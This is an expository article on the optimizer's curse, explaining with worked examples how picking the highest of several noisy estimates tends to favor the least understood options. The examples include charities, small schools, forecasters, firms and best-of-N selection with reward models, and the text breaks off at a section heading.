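# Why choosing the highest estimate favors the least understood options

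## Estimates, errors and choosing the highest estimate

People often make decisions by estimating how good each option would be and choosing the one with the highest estimate. Companies rank investment projects by expected profit, foundations rank charities by the good they do per dollar, and computer programs that learn from past data rank possible actions by predicted reward. The estimates are never exact, so the top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high.

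The option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased on its own. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. A less familiar possibility is that choosing the highest estimate also favors the options people understand least, because those options can be overestimated by more. Whether this happens, and how much value is lost, depends on how the errors behave.

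### True value, estimate and error

Suppose a commuter is considering a new route to work. Travel times vary with traffic and weather, so the route is best measured by the time it would save on average over many mornings, say 5 minutes. This is the route's *true value*, meaning what an option would deliver if chosen, averaged over chance outcomes. The commuter does not know the true value. She tries the route on four mornings and saves an average of 9 minutes. That 9 is her *value estimate*, the number an analysis assigns to an option before the choice. The estimate's *error* is the difference between it and the true value, so her estimate is 4 minutes too high.

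On four other mornings she might have got 3 minutes, or 6. If she repeated the four-morning trial hundreds of times and the results centered on 5, her method would give an *unbiased estimate*, one that is neither too high nor too low on average, before any selection. If she made all her trials during the school holidays, when the roads are empty, her estimates would run high and the method would be biased. An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any single trial, as long as the errors in the two directions cancel out over many trials.

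An option's *error spread* is the standard deviation of the gap between its estimate and its true value, which measures how large the errors usually are. When errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation. If the daily saving has a standard deviation of 6 minutes, an average over four mornings has an error spread of 3 minutes, because the spread of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Thirty-six mornings would reduce it to 1 minute. A *noisy* option is one with a large error spread.

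Bigger decisions can't be repeated a thousand times, as driving the route can. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which named the effect, treats the true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study, while working out the true value would cost millions. Smith and Winkler keep the word "true", though they note that some decision theorists object to it because an option's value depends on what the decision maker knows.

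### Risky outcomes and uncertain estimates

"Uncertain" can describe the outcome of an option or the estimate of its value, and people often confuse the two.

A lottery ticket's payout is very uncertain, but its average payout can be estimated almost exactly. Pennsylvania's state lottery sells a $1 add-on to the Powerball game called Double Play, with set prizes from $7 to $10 million and published odds for each. The average payout is about 53 cents, or slightly less because several winners of the top prize would have to share it. Only about one ticket in 25 wins anything, and the standard deviation of the payout is roughly $600. Yet the error spread of the 53-cent estimate is close to zero, and more research would not change the estimate. The odds of the top prize, for example, follow from the rules, since a player picks five numbers out of 69 and one out of 26, which makes 292,201,338 combinations.

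Developers of a drug that has never been tested in people can estimate its expected benefit from laboratory and animal results, but the estimate may be far off. A 2026 review, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, reports that only about 10% of candidates that enter Phase I trials (the first tests in people) are eventually approved. It attributes some three quarters of the cost of drug development to candidates that looked promising before human testing and then proved ineffective, unsafe or commercially unviable. The 10% figure is well founded for drugs in general, but the value of this particular drug is still very uncertain, and a trial could change the estimate completely.

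More information helps distinguish estimation error from risk, because it shrinks the spread of the errors but doesn't change the risk. After 36 mornings the commuter knows the average saving to within a minute or so, but her travel time on any given day varies as much as before. Error can also exist without risk, as when a train always takes exactly 31 minutes but someone who has never seen the timetable guesses 20.

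Someone who cares only about averages can ignore risk, since an option that pays 53 cents on average is worth 53 cents to them. The spread of the errors still matters to them, because errors help determine which option gets the highest estimate.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options, each with a true value of 0. An analyst estimates each value separately. The estimates are unbiased, so each one averages 0, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. But the analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85. Over many such decisions, the options she recommends will be worth an average of 0.85 less than she estimated.

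A rough count shows where the 0.85 comes from. Each estimate has an even chance of being above 0, so all three are below 0 only one time in eight, and the highest is too high the other seven times. Nothing is wrong with the individual estimates, but keeping only the highest creates a bias because it discards the others, whose errors would have balanced it.

Average disappointment, the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, is proportional to the error spread. With three factory designs of equal worth and an error spread of $10 million, it is $8.5 million. It also grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly, from 0.56 error spreads with two options to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

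Equal true values are the worst case for disappointment. When one option really is much better than the rest, it usually gets the highest estimate on its merits, and luck has less to do with the result. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options whose true values lie an equal distance apart, again with an error spread of 1. The disappointment figures in the original paper came from a faulty simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to it, gave new ones, which are larger and fall more slowly as the options move apart:

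| Distance between neighboring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the differences between options are small compared with the errors, choosing the highest estimate often picks the wrong option and overstates its value by most of the spread of the errors. When the differences are two or three times as large as the errors, it usually picks the best option and overstates its value only slightly.

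The average disappointment also depends on whether the options share their errors. Suppose two options are equally valuable, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher one overstates the value on average. If the two estimates always rise and fall together, the chosen one is too high half the time and too low the other half, and the average disappointment is zero. In practice, options often share some of their errors. For example, several plans for developing one oil field may rely on the same figure for the oil in the ground. An error in that figure raises or lowers every plan's estimate, and if it changes them all equally, it doesn't affect their ranking.

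Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof of the curse that assumes only that the estimates are unbiased. It does not require bell curves or independent errors. Let P (the pick) be the option with the highest estimate, and B (the best) the option with the highest true value. P and B may be the same option.

1. P's estimate is at least as high as B's, because P came top.
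2. P's true value is at most as high as B's, because B is the best.
3. Subtracting true values from estimates, P's error is therefore at least as large as B's error, in every single case.
4. B is the best option whatever the analyst finds, so the estimates play no part in singling it out, and its error averages zero.
5. P's error therefore averages zero or more.

### Where the idea came from

The idea started in the oil business. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, tried to explain why companies that bought drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico were earning less than they had intended. They had a practical reason to ask, because their own company had once won everything it bid on in a sale and strained its budget for a couple of years, according to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*. Thaler (1988) explains their reasoning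 in *The Winner's Curse*. Each bidder has its own experts estimate the value of a tract. The estimates differ widely, and the company with the most optimistic experts tends to win. The engineers said a bidder should feel "ill" after winning against 50 others.

The evidence on how badly this *winner's curse* hurt real oil companies is mixed. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* describes a heated debate among economists over whether the effect exists, since a rational bidder would allow for it and bid less. The paper reports two studies of the same Gulf leases. One found that the leases lost money on average and that only 22% were profitable. The other, using different assumptions about prices and interest rates, found that the firms made money overall, although 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have done better with lower bids.

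Experiments provide cleaner evidence. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 auctions in which business students bid for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. Taking the highest of many bids more than offset the students' tendency to guess low.

The arithmetic of the optimizer's curse is much like that of an auction, except that one decision maker estimates the value of many things instead of many bidders estimating the value of one. Keith Brown made the connection for company budgets in 1974, noting that a firm considering many investment projects and funding a few will tend to earn less than it projected, even if the projections are unbiased across the whole set. In 1984 J. Richard Harrison and James March described the general pattern, which they called postdecision surprise, and showed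 that it arises wherever a decision involves great uncertainty or many alternatives. Smith and Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. They argued that their own field had not fully appreciated it, and that it might be one reason managers distrust the analyses they commission. They recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which is what the decision maker believed about the option's value before seeing the estimate.

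In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) treat all these names as labels for one phenomenon. They class it as a case of regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be more extreme than the true value. They focus on software that learns from data which treatment to give each person. Such software searches a very large set of possible rules, which they say makes the problem much worse because the search can exploit errors in the predictions instead of finding real improvements.

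### Disappointing choices and bad choices

An inflated estimate does not by itself make a choice bad. When three options are all worth 0, the analyst loses nothing by choosing the one with the highest estimate. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) says the curse lies in the forecast of what the decision will yield, not in the decision.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on experiments that compare several treatments, separates the two problems more formally. The average result of the best-looking treatment is a biased forecast of its later performance. But a decision maker who wants to minimize *regret*, the difference in true value between the best available option and the chosen one, only needs to choose the right treatment. According to the paper, the raw averages should work well for that.

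Considering more options can improve the choice while making disappointment more likely. Thaler illustrates Harrison and March's point with a university department that is hiring. The more candidates it interviews, the better the person it hires will be, and the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations. If the department interviewed only two candidates to avoid disappointment, it would end up with weaker colleagues.

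When all the errors follow the same bell curve and nothing else is known that sets the options apart, choosing the highest estimate is the best anyone can do. Every option has had the same chance of a lucky error, so a higher estimate is always better evidence of a higher true value. In practice, though, the errors often have different spreads. The commuter has driven her old route for years, but she may have tried one shortcut on four mornings and heard about another from a neighbor. Ben-Haim's proof still holds for such a list, and she should still expect to be disappointed on average, but the proof doesn't show which route will disappoint her.

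## How unequal errors put the noisiest options at the top

Suppose the commuter is comparing three shortcuts, and each would really save her 5 minutes. She has driven two of them many times, so her estimates are close to 5. She has only heard about the third, and her estimate for it could easily be 15 or minus 5. If it is 15, she will choose the third route. If it is minus 5, she will choose one of the others and never learn that her estimate was wrong. She rejects a route whether its estimate is 1 minute or 10 minutes below the best, so high errors raise the third route's chance of being chosen more than low errors reduce it.

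Smith and Winkler's general analysis allows options to have different levels of uncertainty. How much choosing the highest estimate favors the noisy option depends on the size of the errors and the number of competing options.

### Three equally good options

Suppose three options each have a true value of 0. Their errors are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero, with a spread of 1 for two of the options and 3 for the third. Since the options are equally good, a ranking that favored none of them would put each first a third of the time.

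The noisy option comes first when its estimate beats both of the others. The chance of that takes four steps to work out:

1. Against either rival alone, the noisy option wins half the time. The gap between the two estimates averages zero and is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the spreads.
2. If the two contests were unrelated, the noisy option would win both with a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
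3. The same noisy estimate enters both contests, however, so when it is high enough to beat one rival it usually beats the other too. The correlation between the two gaps is the variance they share, which is the noisy option's 3² = 9, divided by the variance of either gap, which is 9 + 1 = 10. That makes 0.9.
4. When two bell-curve quantities average zero and have a correlation of r, the chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π. For r = 0.9 this is 0.25 + 0.178, or about 43%.

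The two precise options split the remaining 57%, about 29% each. If all three spreads were equal, r would be 0.5 and the formula would give exactly one third.

A rougher calculation gives nearly the same answer. The higher of the two precise estimates averages 0.56, so the noisy estimate has to exceed roughly that to rank first. With an error spread of 3, it does so about 43% of the time.

Raising the third option's error spread to 10 increases its chance of getting the highest estimate to only 48%. An option with very large errors gets the highest estimate about half the time and the lowest about half the time, so its chance of getting the highest approaches 50% but never exceeds it.

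The noisy option is also the most overrated when it wins. Its winning estimates average 2.65, while those of a precise option average 0.71, though both options have a true value of 0. Choosing the highest estimate loses value only when the options' true values differ.

### More rivals

A noisy option's advantage, relative to an equal chance of coming first, grows with the length of the list. Suppose all options are equally good, but one has an error spread of 3 and the others have an error spread of 1. The noisy option comes first 31% of the time on a list of ten and 20% of the time on a list of a hundred, compared with equal chances of 10% and 1%. The highest of many precise estimates lies well above the true value, and the noisy option is far more likely to reach that level than any one precise option.

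March (1991) found the same pattern in a model of organizations competing for first place. Each organization's performance is a random draw from a bell curve, and one organization's curve has a different average and variance from the rest. Against a single rival, a higher average always gives an advantage, whatever the variance. Against several rivals, extra variance can make up for a lower average, and as the number of rivals grows without limit, the average becomes irrelevant. The winner in March's model really did perform best, whereas a noisy option that ranks first may only have the luckiest estimate.

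### Well-evidenced and speculative charities

Real lists usually contain several poorly understood options, and their true values differ. In February 2026 the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated such a list in *The best cause will disappoint you*. An imaginary evaluator ranks 30 charities by lives saved per million dollars. The true values come from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, so about half the charities do harm.

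In the first version, every estimate had an error spread of 50. In the median run, the top charity's estimate was too high by about 50 lives, or roughly 25%. The evaluator still picked the truly best charity slightly more than half the time, and most of the other picks were among the best three.

In the second version, 15 of the charities were well-evidenced, with an error spread of 50 as before, and the other 15 were speculative, with an error spread of 200. Both groups' true values came from the same bell curve, so the speculative charities were no better or worse on average.

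When true values and errors are independent, their variances add. The well-evidenced estimates have a standard deviation of √(100² + 50²), or about 112 lives. For the speculative ones it is √(100² + 200²), or about 224. Both sets of estimates average 0, but the chance of a high one is very different:

| Estimate above | Well-evidenced charity | Speculative charity |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 81% | 67% |
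| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 19% | 33% |
| 250 | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| 400 | 0.02% | 3.7% |

A speculative charity is about ten times as likely as a well-evidenced one to have an estimate above 250, and about 200 times as likely to have one above 400. With 15 charities in each group, the chance that at least one has an estimate above 250 is 88% for the speculative group and 17% for the well-evidenced group.

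Over ten thousand runs, a speculative charity came first 93% of the time. About 70% of the time, the best-looking charity in the other group would have saved more lives than the one the evaluator chose. Always funding the best-looking well-evidenced charity saved nearly twice as many lives on average as funding whichever charity came first.

The factor of two follows from the spreads. The highest of 15 bell-curve estimates lies on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 194 lives for the well-evidenced group and 388 for the speculative group. Differences in true value account for 80% of the variance in the well-evidenced estimates (100² out of 112²) but only 20% in the speculative ones (100² out of 224²). On average, the same percentages of the winning estimates are real, so the best-looking well-evidenced charity saves about 155 lives and the best-looking speculative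 one about 78. The speculative charity therefore looks twice as good as the well-evidenced one when it is half as good. If titotal's evaluator shrinks each estimate to allow for its noise, they instead pick a well-evidenced charity about 90% of the time.

This depends on the two groups having the same range of true values, and titotal warns that other assumptions would give other results. If the speculative charities' true values instead had a standard deviation of 200 and their errors a standard deviation of 100, their estimates would have the same standard deviation as before, 224, and the evaluator would again choose a speculative charity 93% of the time. This time it would usually be the right choice, because the best-looking speculative charity would save about 310 lives, twice as many as the best-looking well-evidenced one. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the estimates alone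 whether speculative options dominate a ranking because they are badly measured or because some of them are exceptionally good.

### Very long lists

On a very long list, error spread can affect which option ranks first more than true value does. Suppose the highest estimate is 1,000 lives. A well-evidenced charity that really saves 300 lives would need an error of 700 to reach it, which is 14 times its error spread. A speculative charity that saves nobody would need an error of 1,000, which is only 5 times its error spread. Both errors are rare, but the well-evidenced charity's is far rarer.

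Software that generates text can run into this problem when it uses *best-of-N*, a method that writes N candidate answers to a question and returns the one that a scoring model rates highest. The scoring model, or *reward model*, has learned to predict how good people would judge an answer to be. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study what happens as N grows when the scoring errors follow a bell curve but are larger for some answers than for others. The quality of the returned answer converges on whatever quality level has the largest errors, a result they call "scale beats shift". If that level is below average, best-of-N with a large enough N does worse than picking an answer at random.

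In simulations with up to 512 candidates, the quality of the selected answer kept improving in all six versions where the errors were largest for the best answers, because the noise pushed good answers to the top. When the errors were largest for the worst answers, quality eventually fell in four of six versions, and in the most extreme one it ended below that of a random pick. Rank accuracy, an overall measure of how well the scores order the answers, was still 0.83 in one of the versions where quality fell. With real reward models, quality rarely fell at large numbers of candidates, and only in programming tasks. The theoretical result describes an endless search, and its effects may appear only with far more candidates than anyone generates.

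### When noise makes no difference, or hurts

With only two options that are equally good, the noisy one has no advantage, since each wins half the time.

When there are only two options, noise in the worse option's estimate raises its chance of getting the higher estimate, but never above 50%. Against a rival with an error spread of 1, an option worth 1 less wins 24% of the time if its own error spread is also 1, 38% if it is 3, and 46% if it is 10. Noise hurts an option worth 1 more than its rival, which wins 76%, 62% and 54% of the time at the same three spreads. With enough noise, each option wins about half the time, whatever their true values.

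On a longer list, a worse option with a noisier estimate can come first more often than any of the better ones. Suppose nine options are worth 0 and have an error spread of 1, while a tenth is worth −1 and has an error spread of 3. The tenth has the highest estimate about 21% of the time, more than twice as often as any one of the others.

In all these cases, noise helps an option when the estimate it has to beat is above its own true value, and hurts it when that estimate is below. Picking one winner from a long list sets a high bar, which favors noisy options. Dropping only the worst options sets a low bar, and noisy options are more likely to fall below it by bad luck. If titotal's evaluator kept every charity with an estimate above −100, 81% of the well-evidenced charities would remain but only 67% of the speculative ones, although the two groups are equally good.

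When evaluators judge one group of candidates less precisely than another and simply accept the highest scores, the less precisely judged group gets more than its share of places if fewer than half of all candidates are accepted. It gets less than its share if more than half are accepted, and exactly its share at one half. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) prove this in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* for a large pool of job or college candidates from two groups of equal ability. Evaluators may judge a group less precisely because they have seen few candidates like them, as perhaps happens with women applying to run large French companies or applicants from foreign schools. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* finds the same threshold for contestants choosing how much risk to take: a riskier performance helps when fewer than half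 of them win, and a safer one helps when more than half do.

A fixed passing mark works in a similar way. Lu and Smits (2026) show in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that when values and errors follow independent bell curves, more noise raises the share of options that pass if fewer than half would pass without it, and lowers it if more than half would.

Noise affects how good the chosen options are, as well as how many noisy ones get through. Lu and Smits prove that when the number of places is fixed, shrinking all the errors by the same proportion never makes the selected group worse, whatever the distribution of values and errors. With a fixed passing mark, however, if more than about 80% of options would pass without noise and the errors are independent of true value, some noise can raise the average quality of those that pass, because it removes many that would only just have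 passed. Even then, noise does harm overall, because the selection loses options worth having.

Evaluators can recover some of the lost quality without knowing how large the errors are. Emelianov and colleagues show that accepting the same fraction of each group always raises the average ability of those chosen, unless the fraction is exactly half, when it changes nothing. An ideal evaluator who knew the error spreads and was accepting fewer than half of the candidates would go further and take a smaller fraction of the group that is harder to judge. The proofs assume that evaluators have no bias against either group, and a real evaluator who underrates unfamiliar candidates could easily choose too few of them.

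### Small schools at both ends of the ranking

Noise pushes estimates in both directions, so noisy options should also be common at the bottom of a ranking. Looking there is a simple check on whether the options at the top are really better.

Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, describes a case where the equation could have helped funders. In the late 1990s the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation began supporting small schools across the United States, and other foundations and the federal Department of Education joined in. Several cities split large schools into smaller ones. Part of the argument for small schools was that they were unusually common among the schools with the best test scores.

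A school's average score depends on which children happen to be enrolled that year, and in a small school a few strong or weak pupils can move it a lot. Wainer and Harris Zwerling looked at the fifth-grade scores of 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 highest-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest (the smallest 3%), four times as many as chance would produce, but nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools were too. Overall, size had almost no relation to fifth-grade scores. In the eleventh grade, where larger schools can offer more courses and more specialized teachers, students at bigger schools did better on average.

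By 2001 the foundation's education grants came to about $1.7 billion, and Wainer blames ignorance of how averages vary for more than a billion dollars of misdirected spending. A high school near Seattle with 1,800 students was split into five schools with almost a million dollars from the foundation. Students complained that each new school had only one English teacher and one mathematics teacher. In 2005 the foundation announced that it was moving away from converting large high schools into smaller ones.

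Wainer describes a similar pattern in kidney cancer rates. The American counties with the lowest rates and those with the highest are both mostly rural, and they are often next to each other. Both groups have small populations. In a county of 100 people, a single death is enough to move the county from the lowest rates to among the highest. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that country living protects people.

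Small units can appear at both the top and the bottom of a ranking even when their average differs from that of large units, as the eleventh-grade scores show. Finding out whether the averages differ requires comparing them, because the top of the list alone gives no information about them. A funder choosing the best school, charity or treatment seldom looks at the bottom of the list.

### Changing the assumptions

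In March 2026 the blogger behind the charity simulation published six experiments that changed its assumptions. Most of the experiments used 30 charities whose true values had a standard deviation of 100 and whose estimates had an error spread of 200.

Choosing the highest estimate favored noisy options even without two distinct groups. In one experiment, each charity had its own error spread, and the spreads rose evenly from 1 to 200 across the charities. Most winners still had large error spreads. The median winner had an estimate of 321 lives and a true value of 111.

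Making all the estimates more pessimistic did not help either. To bring the top charity's estimate down to its true value, the evaluators would have had to underrate every charity by an average of 350 lives, which is more than even the best charity actually saved. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate also would not change which charity ranks first.

The shape of the distribution of true values mattered more. Lopsided distributions, in which few charities did serious harm, made little difference. But when true values were *long-tailed*, meaning that a few charities were far better than the rest, the top charity's estimate came much closer to the truth and the evaluator's pick saved many more lives, because ordinary errors can't hide a charity that is so much better than the others. Long-tailed errors have the opposite effect.

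Shared errors also helped. The more of their errors the charities shared, the less inflated the winner's estimate was and the higher the winner's true value. The blogger doubts that strong correlations between errors are common. For example, a wrong figure for malaria in Uganda would affect the estimates for both vaccines and bed nets there, but probably not those for a program that gives people cash.

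It matters which charities share the errors. Suppose the 15 speculative charities in the two-group example all depend on one uncertain assumption, so their estimates are too high or too low by the same amount, again with a standard deviation of 200. The well-evidenced charities keep their independent errors. The speculative group then has one chance of a lucky error instead of 15, so a speculative charity comes first a little less than half the time, down from 93%.

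Splitting the money among the top few charities reduced the overestimate, but in most versions it also reduced the number of lives saved. It saved more lives in a version where one charity was ten times as noisy as the others and the evaluator didn't know which, because some of the money reached an ordinary charity that the noisy one had pushed down the list.

The remaining experiment estimated how much it would be worth paying to reduce the errors. When all 30 charities had an error spread of 200, the top one saved 85 lives per million dollars. With an error spread of 50, the top one saved 181. A funder with $100 million could therefore spend up to $53 million on research that reduced the spread from 200 to 50, give away the rest, and still save more lives. The blogger does not recommend spending half an endowment on research in practice, because the $53 million figure depends on how widely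 the true values in the model vary.

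## When a very high estimate is a sign of an unreliable one

titotal's evaluator knew which charities were speculative and could discount their estimates. People often lack that information. A foundation may receive 30 proposals, each with a figure for lives saved, and have no way to tell which figures come from careful trials and which from guesses. The figures themselves are then a clue, because a very high one is more likely to be a guess. Past a certain point, a higher estimate can even mean a lower expected true value.

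### Charities without labels

Suppose the charities' true values again follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. Each charity is equally likely to have an error spread of 50 or 200, and the evaluator can't tell which.

If each charity were labeled as well-evidenced or speculative, the evaluator would expect the true value to be 80% of the estimate for a well-evidenced charity and 20% for a speculative one. An estimate of 225 lives per million dollars would then mean an expected 180 lives in the first case and 45 in the second. Without labels, the expected true value lies between 45 and 180, depending on how likely each kind of charity is to get an estimate of 225.

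An estimate of 225 is about two standard deviations above average for well-evidenced charities, whose estimates have a standard deviation of about 112, but only one for speculative charities, whose estimates have a standard deviation of about 224. The height of a bell curve z standard deviations from its center is proportional to exp(−z²/2) divided by the standard deviation, so an estimate of 225 is about 2.3 times as likely to come from a speculative charity as from a well-evidenced one. This gives a 69.5% chance that this charity is speculative. Its expected true value is 0.305 × 180 + 0.695 × 45, or about 86 lives.

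An estimate of 340 lives is about three standard deviations above average for a well-evidenced charity and one and a half for a speculative one. It is 16 times as likely to come from a speculative charity as from a well-evidenced one, so the chance that this charity is speculative is 94%. Its expected true value is 272 lives if it is well-evidenced and 68 if it is speculative. The weighted average is 0.059 × 272 + 0.941 × 68, or about 80 lives, which makes this charity a worse choice than the one with the lower estimate.

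| Estimate | Chance that the charity is speculative | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 56 |
| 150 | 50% | 75 |
| 225 | 70% | 86 |
| 340 | 94% | 80 |
| 400 | 98% | 84 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 100 |

Once the estimate passes 340, the charity is almost certainly speculative, and its expected true value rises again, by a fifth of any further increase in the estimate. The expected true value doesn't get back to 86 until the estimate reaches about 417. On a list of 30 such charities, the highest estimate falls between 225 and 417 more than half the time.

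The dip is shallow, so an evaluator who picks a charity estimated at 340 over one estimated at 225 saves only 6 fewer lives on average. But the expected true value stays between 80 and 86 for every estimate from 170 to 417, so ranking charities within that range by their estimates is almost pointless.

The expected true value falls as the estimate rises only if the hidden differences in error spread are large. If the speculative charities had an error spread of 150, a higher estimate would always mean a higher expected true value. A dip first appears when their spread is about 175, three and a half times that of the well-evidenced charities. With a spread of 1,000, the expected true value would peak at about 105 lives, for an estimate near 195, and would fall to about 5 lives for an estimate of 500.

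When every option has the same known error spread, expected quality doesn't dip at very high estimates. If quality and error also follow bell curves, expected quality rises in a straight line with measured performance, as the blog post *How much do you believe your results* explains.

### Winning streaks and hit singles

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, who study luck in business, published a similar result in 2012, in which a person's success is the estimate and their skill is the true value. According to the health website The Doctor Will See You Now, their simulation had five million players, who each played 50 rounds that ended in success or failure. Each player started with a randomly drawn skill level and a dependence, which set how much the result of one round raised the chance of the same result in the next.

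Expected skill was highest among players who succeeded in about 40 of the 50 rounds and fell as the number of successes rose further, so the players who succeeded in all 50 were not the most skilled.

Dependence between rounds has much the same effect as a hidden error spread. When a player's dependence is low, each round is nearly an independent test of skill, so the total mostly reflects skill. When it is high, a little early luck can decide most of the later rounds. A perfect score is therefore mainly a sign of high dependence. Denrell gives the same intuition on his web page.

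Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck* that the result holds only if skill varies less between people than the strength of the reinforcement does. If a few players were far more skilled than everyone else, a perfect score would again suggest high skill.

Liu and Tsay also describe an analysis of 8,297 acts on the Billboard 100, an American chart of popular songs, from 1980 to 2008. When an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked at about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. Ordinary regression to the mean would make the top acts fall the furthest, but their next singles would still rank ahead of everyone else's. Luck can explain why they fell behind, but chart data can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in taste after a fad.

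The dip can also come in the middle of the range. *When reinforcing processes generate an outcome-quality dip* (Denrell and Liu, 2021) describes shoppers who choose between equally priced products partly by quality and partly by past popularity. When the effect of past popularity is strong, products of medium popularity can be worse on average than less popular ones. The expected true value of the unlabeled charities also dips and then recovers as the estimate rises, because the very highest estimates belong almost entirely to speculative charities, and the better speculative charities tend to get higher estimates.

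### Forecasters who predicted a surprise

Forecasters differ in how noisy they are, and their clients usually can't see the difference. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that an extreme forecast can be a sign of a noisy forecaster even when it turns out to be correct. The reasoning, summarized in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who overreact to a few signals predict them more often, and so are more likely to have predicted one when it happens.

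Suppose 20 of 100 forecasters overreact and predict a boom in one quarter out of four, while the other 80 are more careful and predict one in one quarter out of 50. In a typical quarter, five of the 20 and one or two of the 80 predict a boom. If the predictions are unrelated to whether a boom happens, then when one does happen, about 75% of the forecasters who predicted it are overreactors. The careful forecasters would have some foresight, which would lower that percentage.

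Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on economists' forecasts in The Wall Street Journal. The forecasts covered interest rates and inflation each quarter for three years, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts were off by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others, Denrell told Harvard Business Review in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation and came closest to the actual outcome in the last period. He credited an intuition from visiting a California company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

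In these cases, a client who hired the analyst with the most impressive successes would have hired the least accurate one. They are individual cases from a short record, so they don't show how inaccurate a typical forecaster with one big success is.

### Lasting luck and long tails

Real errors usually come in more than two sizes. Each option may have its own unknown error spread, usually moderate but occasionally enormous. Mixing bell curves with many different spreads produces a distribution with far more extreme values than a single bell curve. One such mixture is Student's t-distribution. In its most extreme standard version, with one degree of freedom, very large values are so common that it has no meaningful average.

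Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, used that version to represent luck. They simulated 50 competing firms, each equally likely to have high skill, worth 1, or low skill, worth 0. A firm's performance was its skill plus its luck. In every period the worst-performing 10% of firms left the market, and new firms with fresh draws of skill and luck replaced them. Denrell and colleagues ran the simulation 10,000 times for each kind of luck:

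| | Luck follows a bell curve | Luck is long-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm keeps its first draw of luck | The share of skilled firms keeps rising | The share rises, then falls back toward 50% |
| Each firm draws new luck every period | The share keeps rising | The share keeps rising |

When luck is long-tailed and each firm draws its luck once and keeps it, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20. The performance needed to survive rises every period, so long survival shows only that a firm's skill and luck add up to a very large number.

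With bell-curve luck that has a standard deviation of 1, skilled firms make up 76% of those performing above 1 and 98% of those above 4. With long-tailed luck, they make up 67% of firms above 1, 57% of firms above 4 and barely more than half of firms above 100. To perform above 100, an unskilled firm needs a draw above 100 and a skilled one needs a draw above 99, which are almost equally likely when luck is long-tailed.

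A distribution is long-tailed if, for any fixed amount, a value that exceeds a high enough threshold will almost certainly exceed it by more than that amount. Denrell and colleagues prove that, as the threshold rises without limit, the share of firms above it that are skilled returns to its starting value of 50% if and only if luck is long-tailed. The Laplace distribution, which is two exponential curves placed back to back, produces more extreme values than a bell curve but isn't long-tailed. If luck follows this distribution, the share of skilled firms rises and then levels off.

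When luck changes every period, a long-lived firm has passed many separate tests. The early ones, when the bar was still moderate, were informative even if the later ones weren't. By contrast, a committee that puts grant proposals through five rounds of cuts using the same forecasts learns nothing new after the first round, and the later rounds only raise the bar. An independent second estimate for each finalist would provide a new test.

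The share of skilled firms can fall even if luck is only partly permanent. In a variation in which the worst 35% of firms left each period, the share eventually fell if 90% of a firm's performance carried over to the next period, but only leveled off if 80% did. The share never fell if firms had to clear a fixed bar instead of outperforming one another. Picking the highest estimate is more like outperforming others, because the bar rises with the number of options.

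A firm that became popular early through luck may keep its customers, so average performance rises even while average skill falls. An investor who expects the market to stay the same may reasonably prefer the lucky firm, but someone who wants to copy its methods should not. An error in an estimate has no lasting benefit, because an option delivers only its true value.

Long-tailed errors are more serious than the two-spread example suggests. Suppose the charities' true values have a standard deviation of 100, as before, and the errors in their estimates follow the t-distribution, scaled so that half the errors are smaller than 50. The expected true value is then about 90 lives for an estimate of 150, about 21 for an estimate of 1,000, and about 2 for an estimate of 10,000. It does not rise again at higher estimates, because a larger error always explains the estimate better than a better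 charity does. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model with long-tailed errors.

### When the true values have the longer tail

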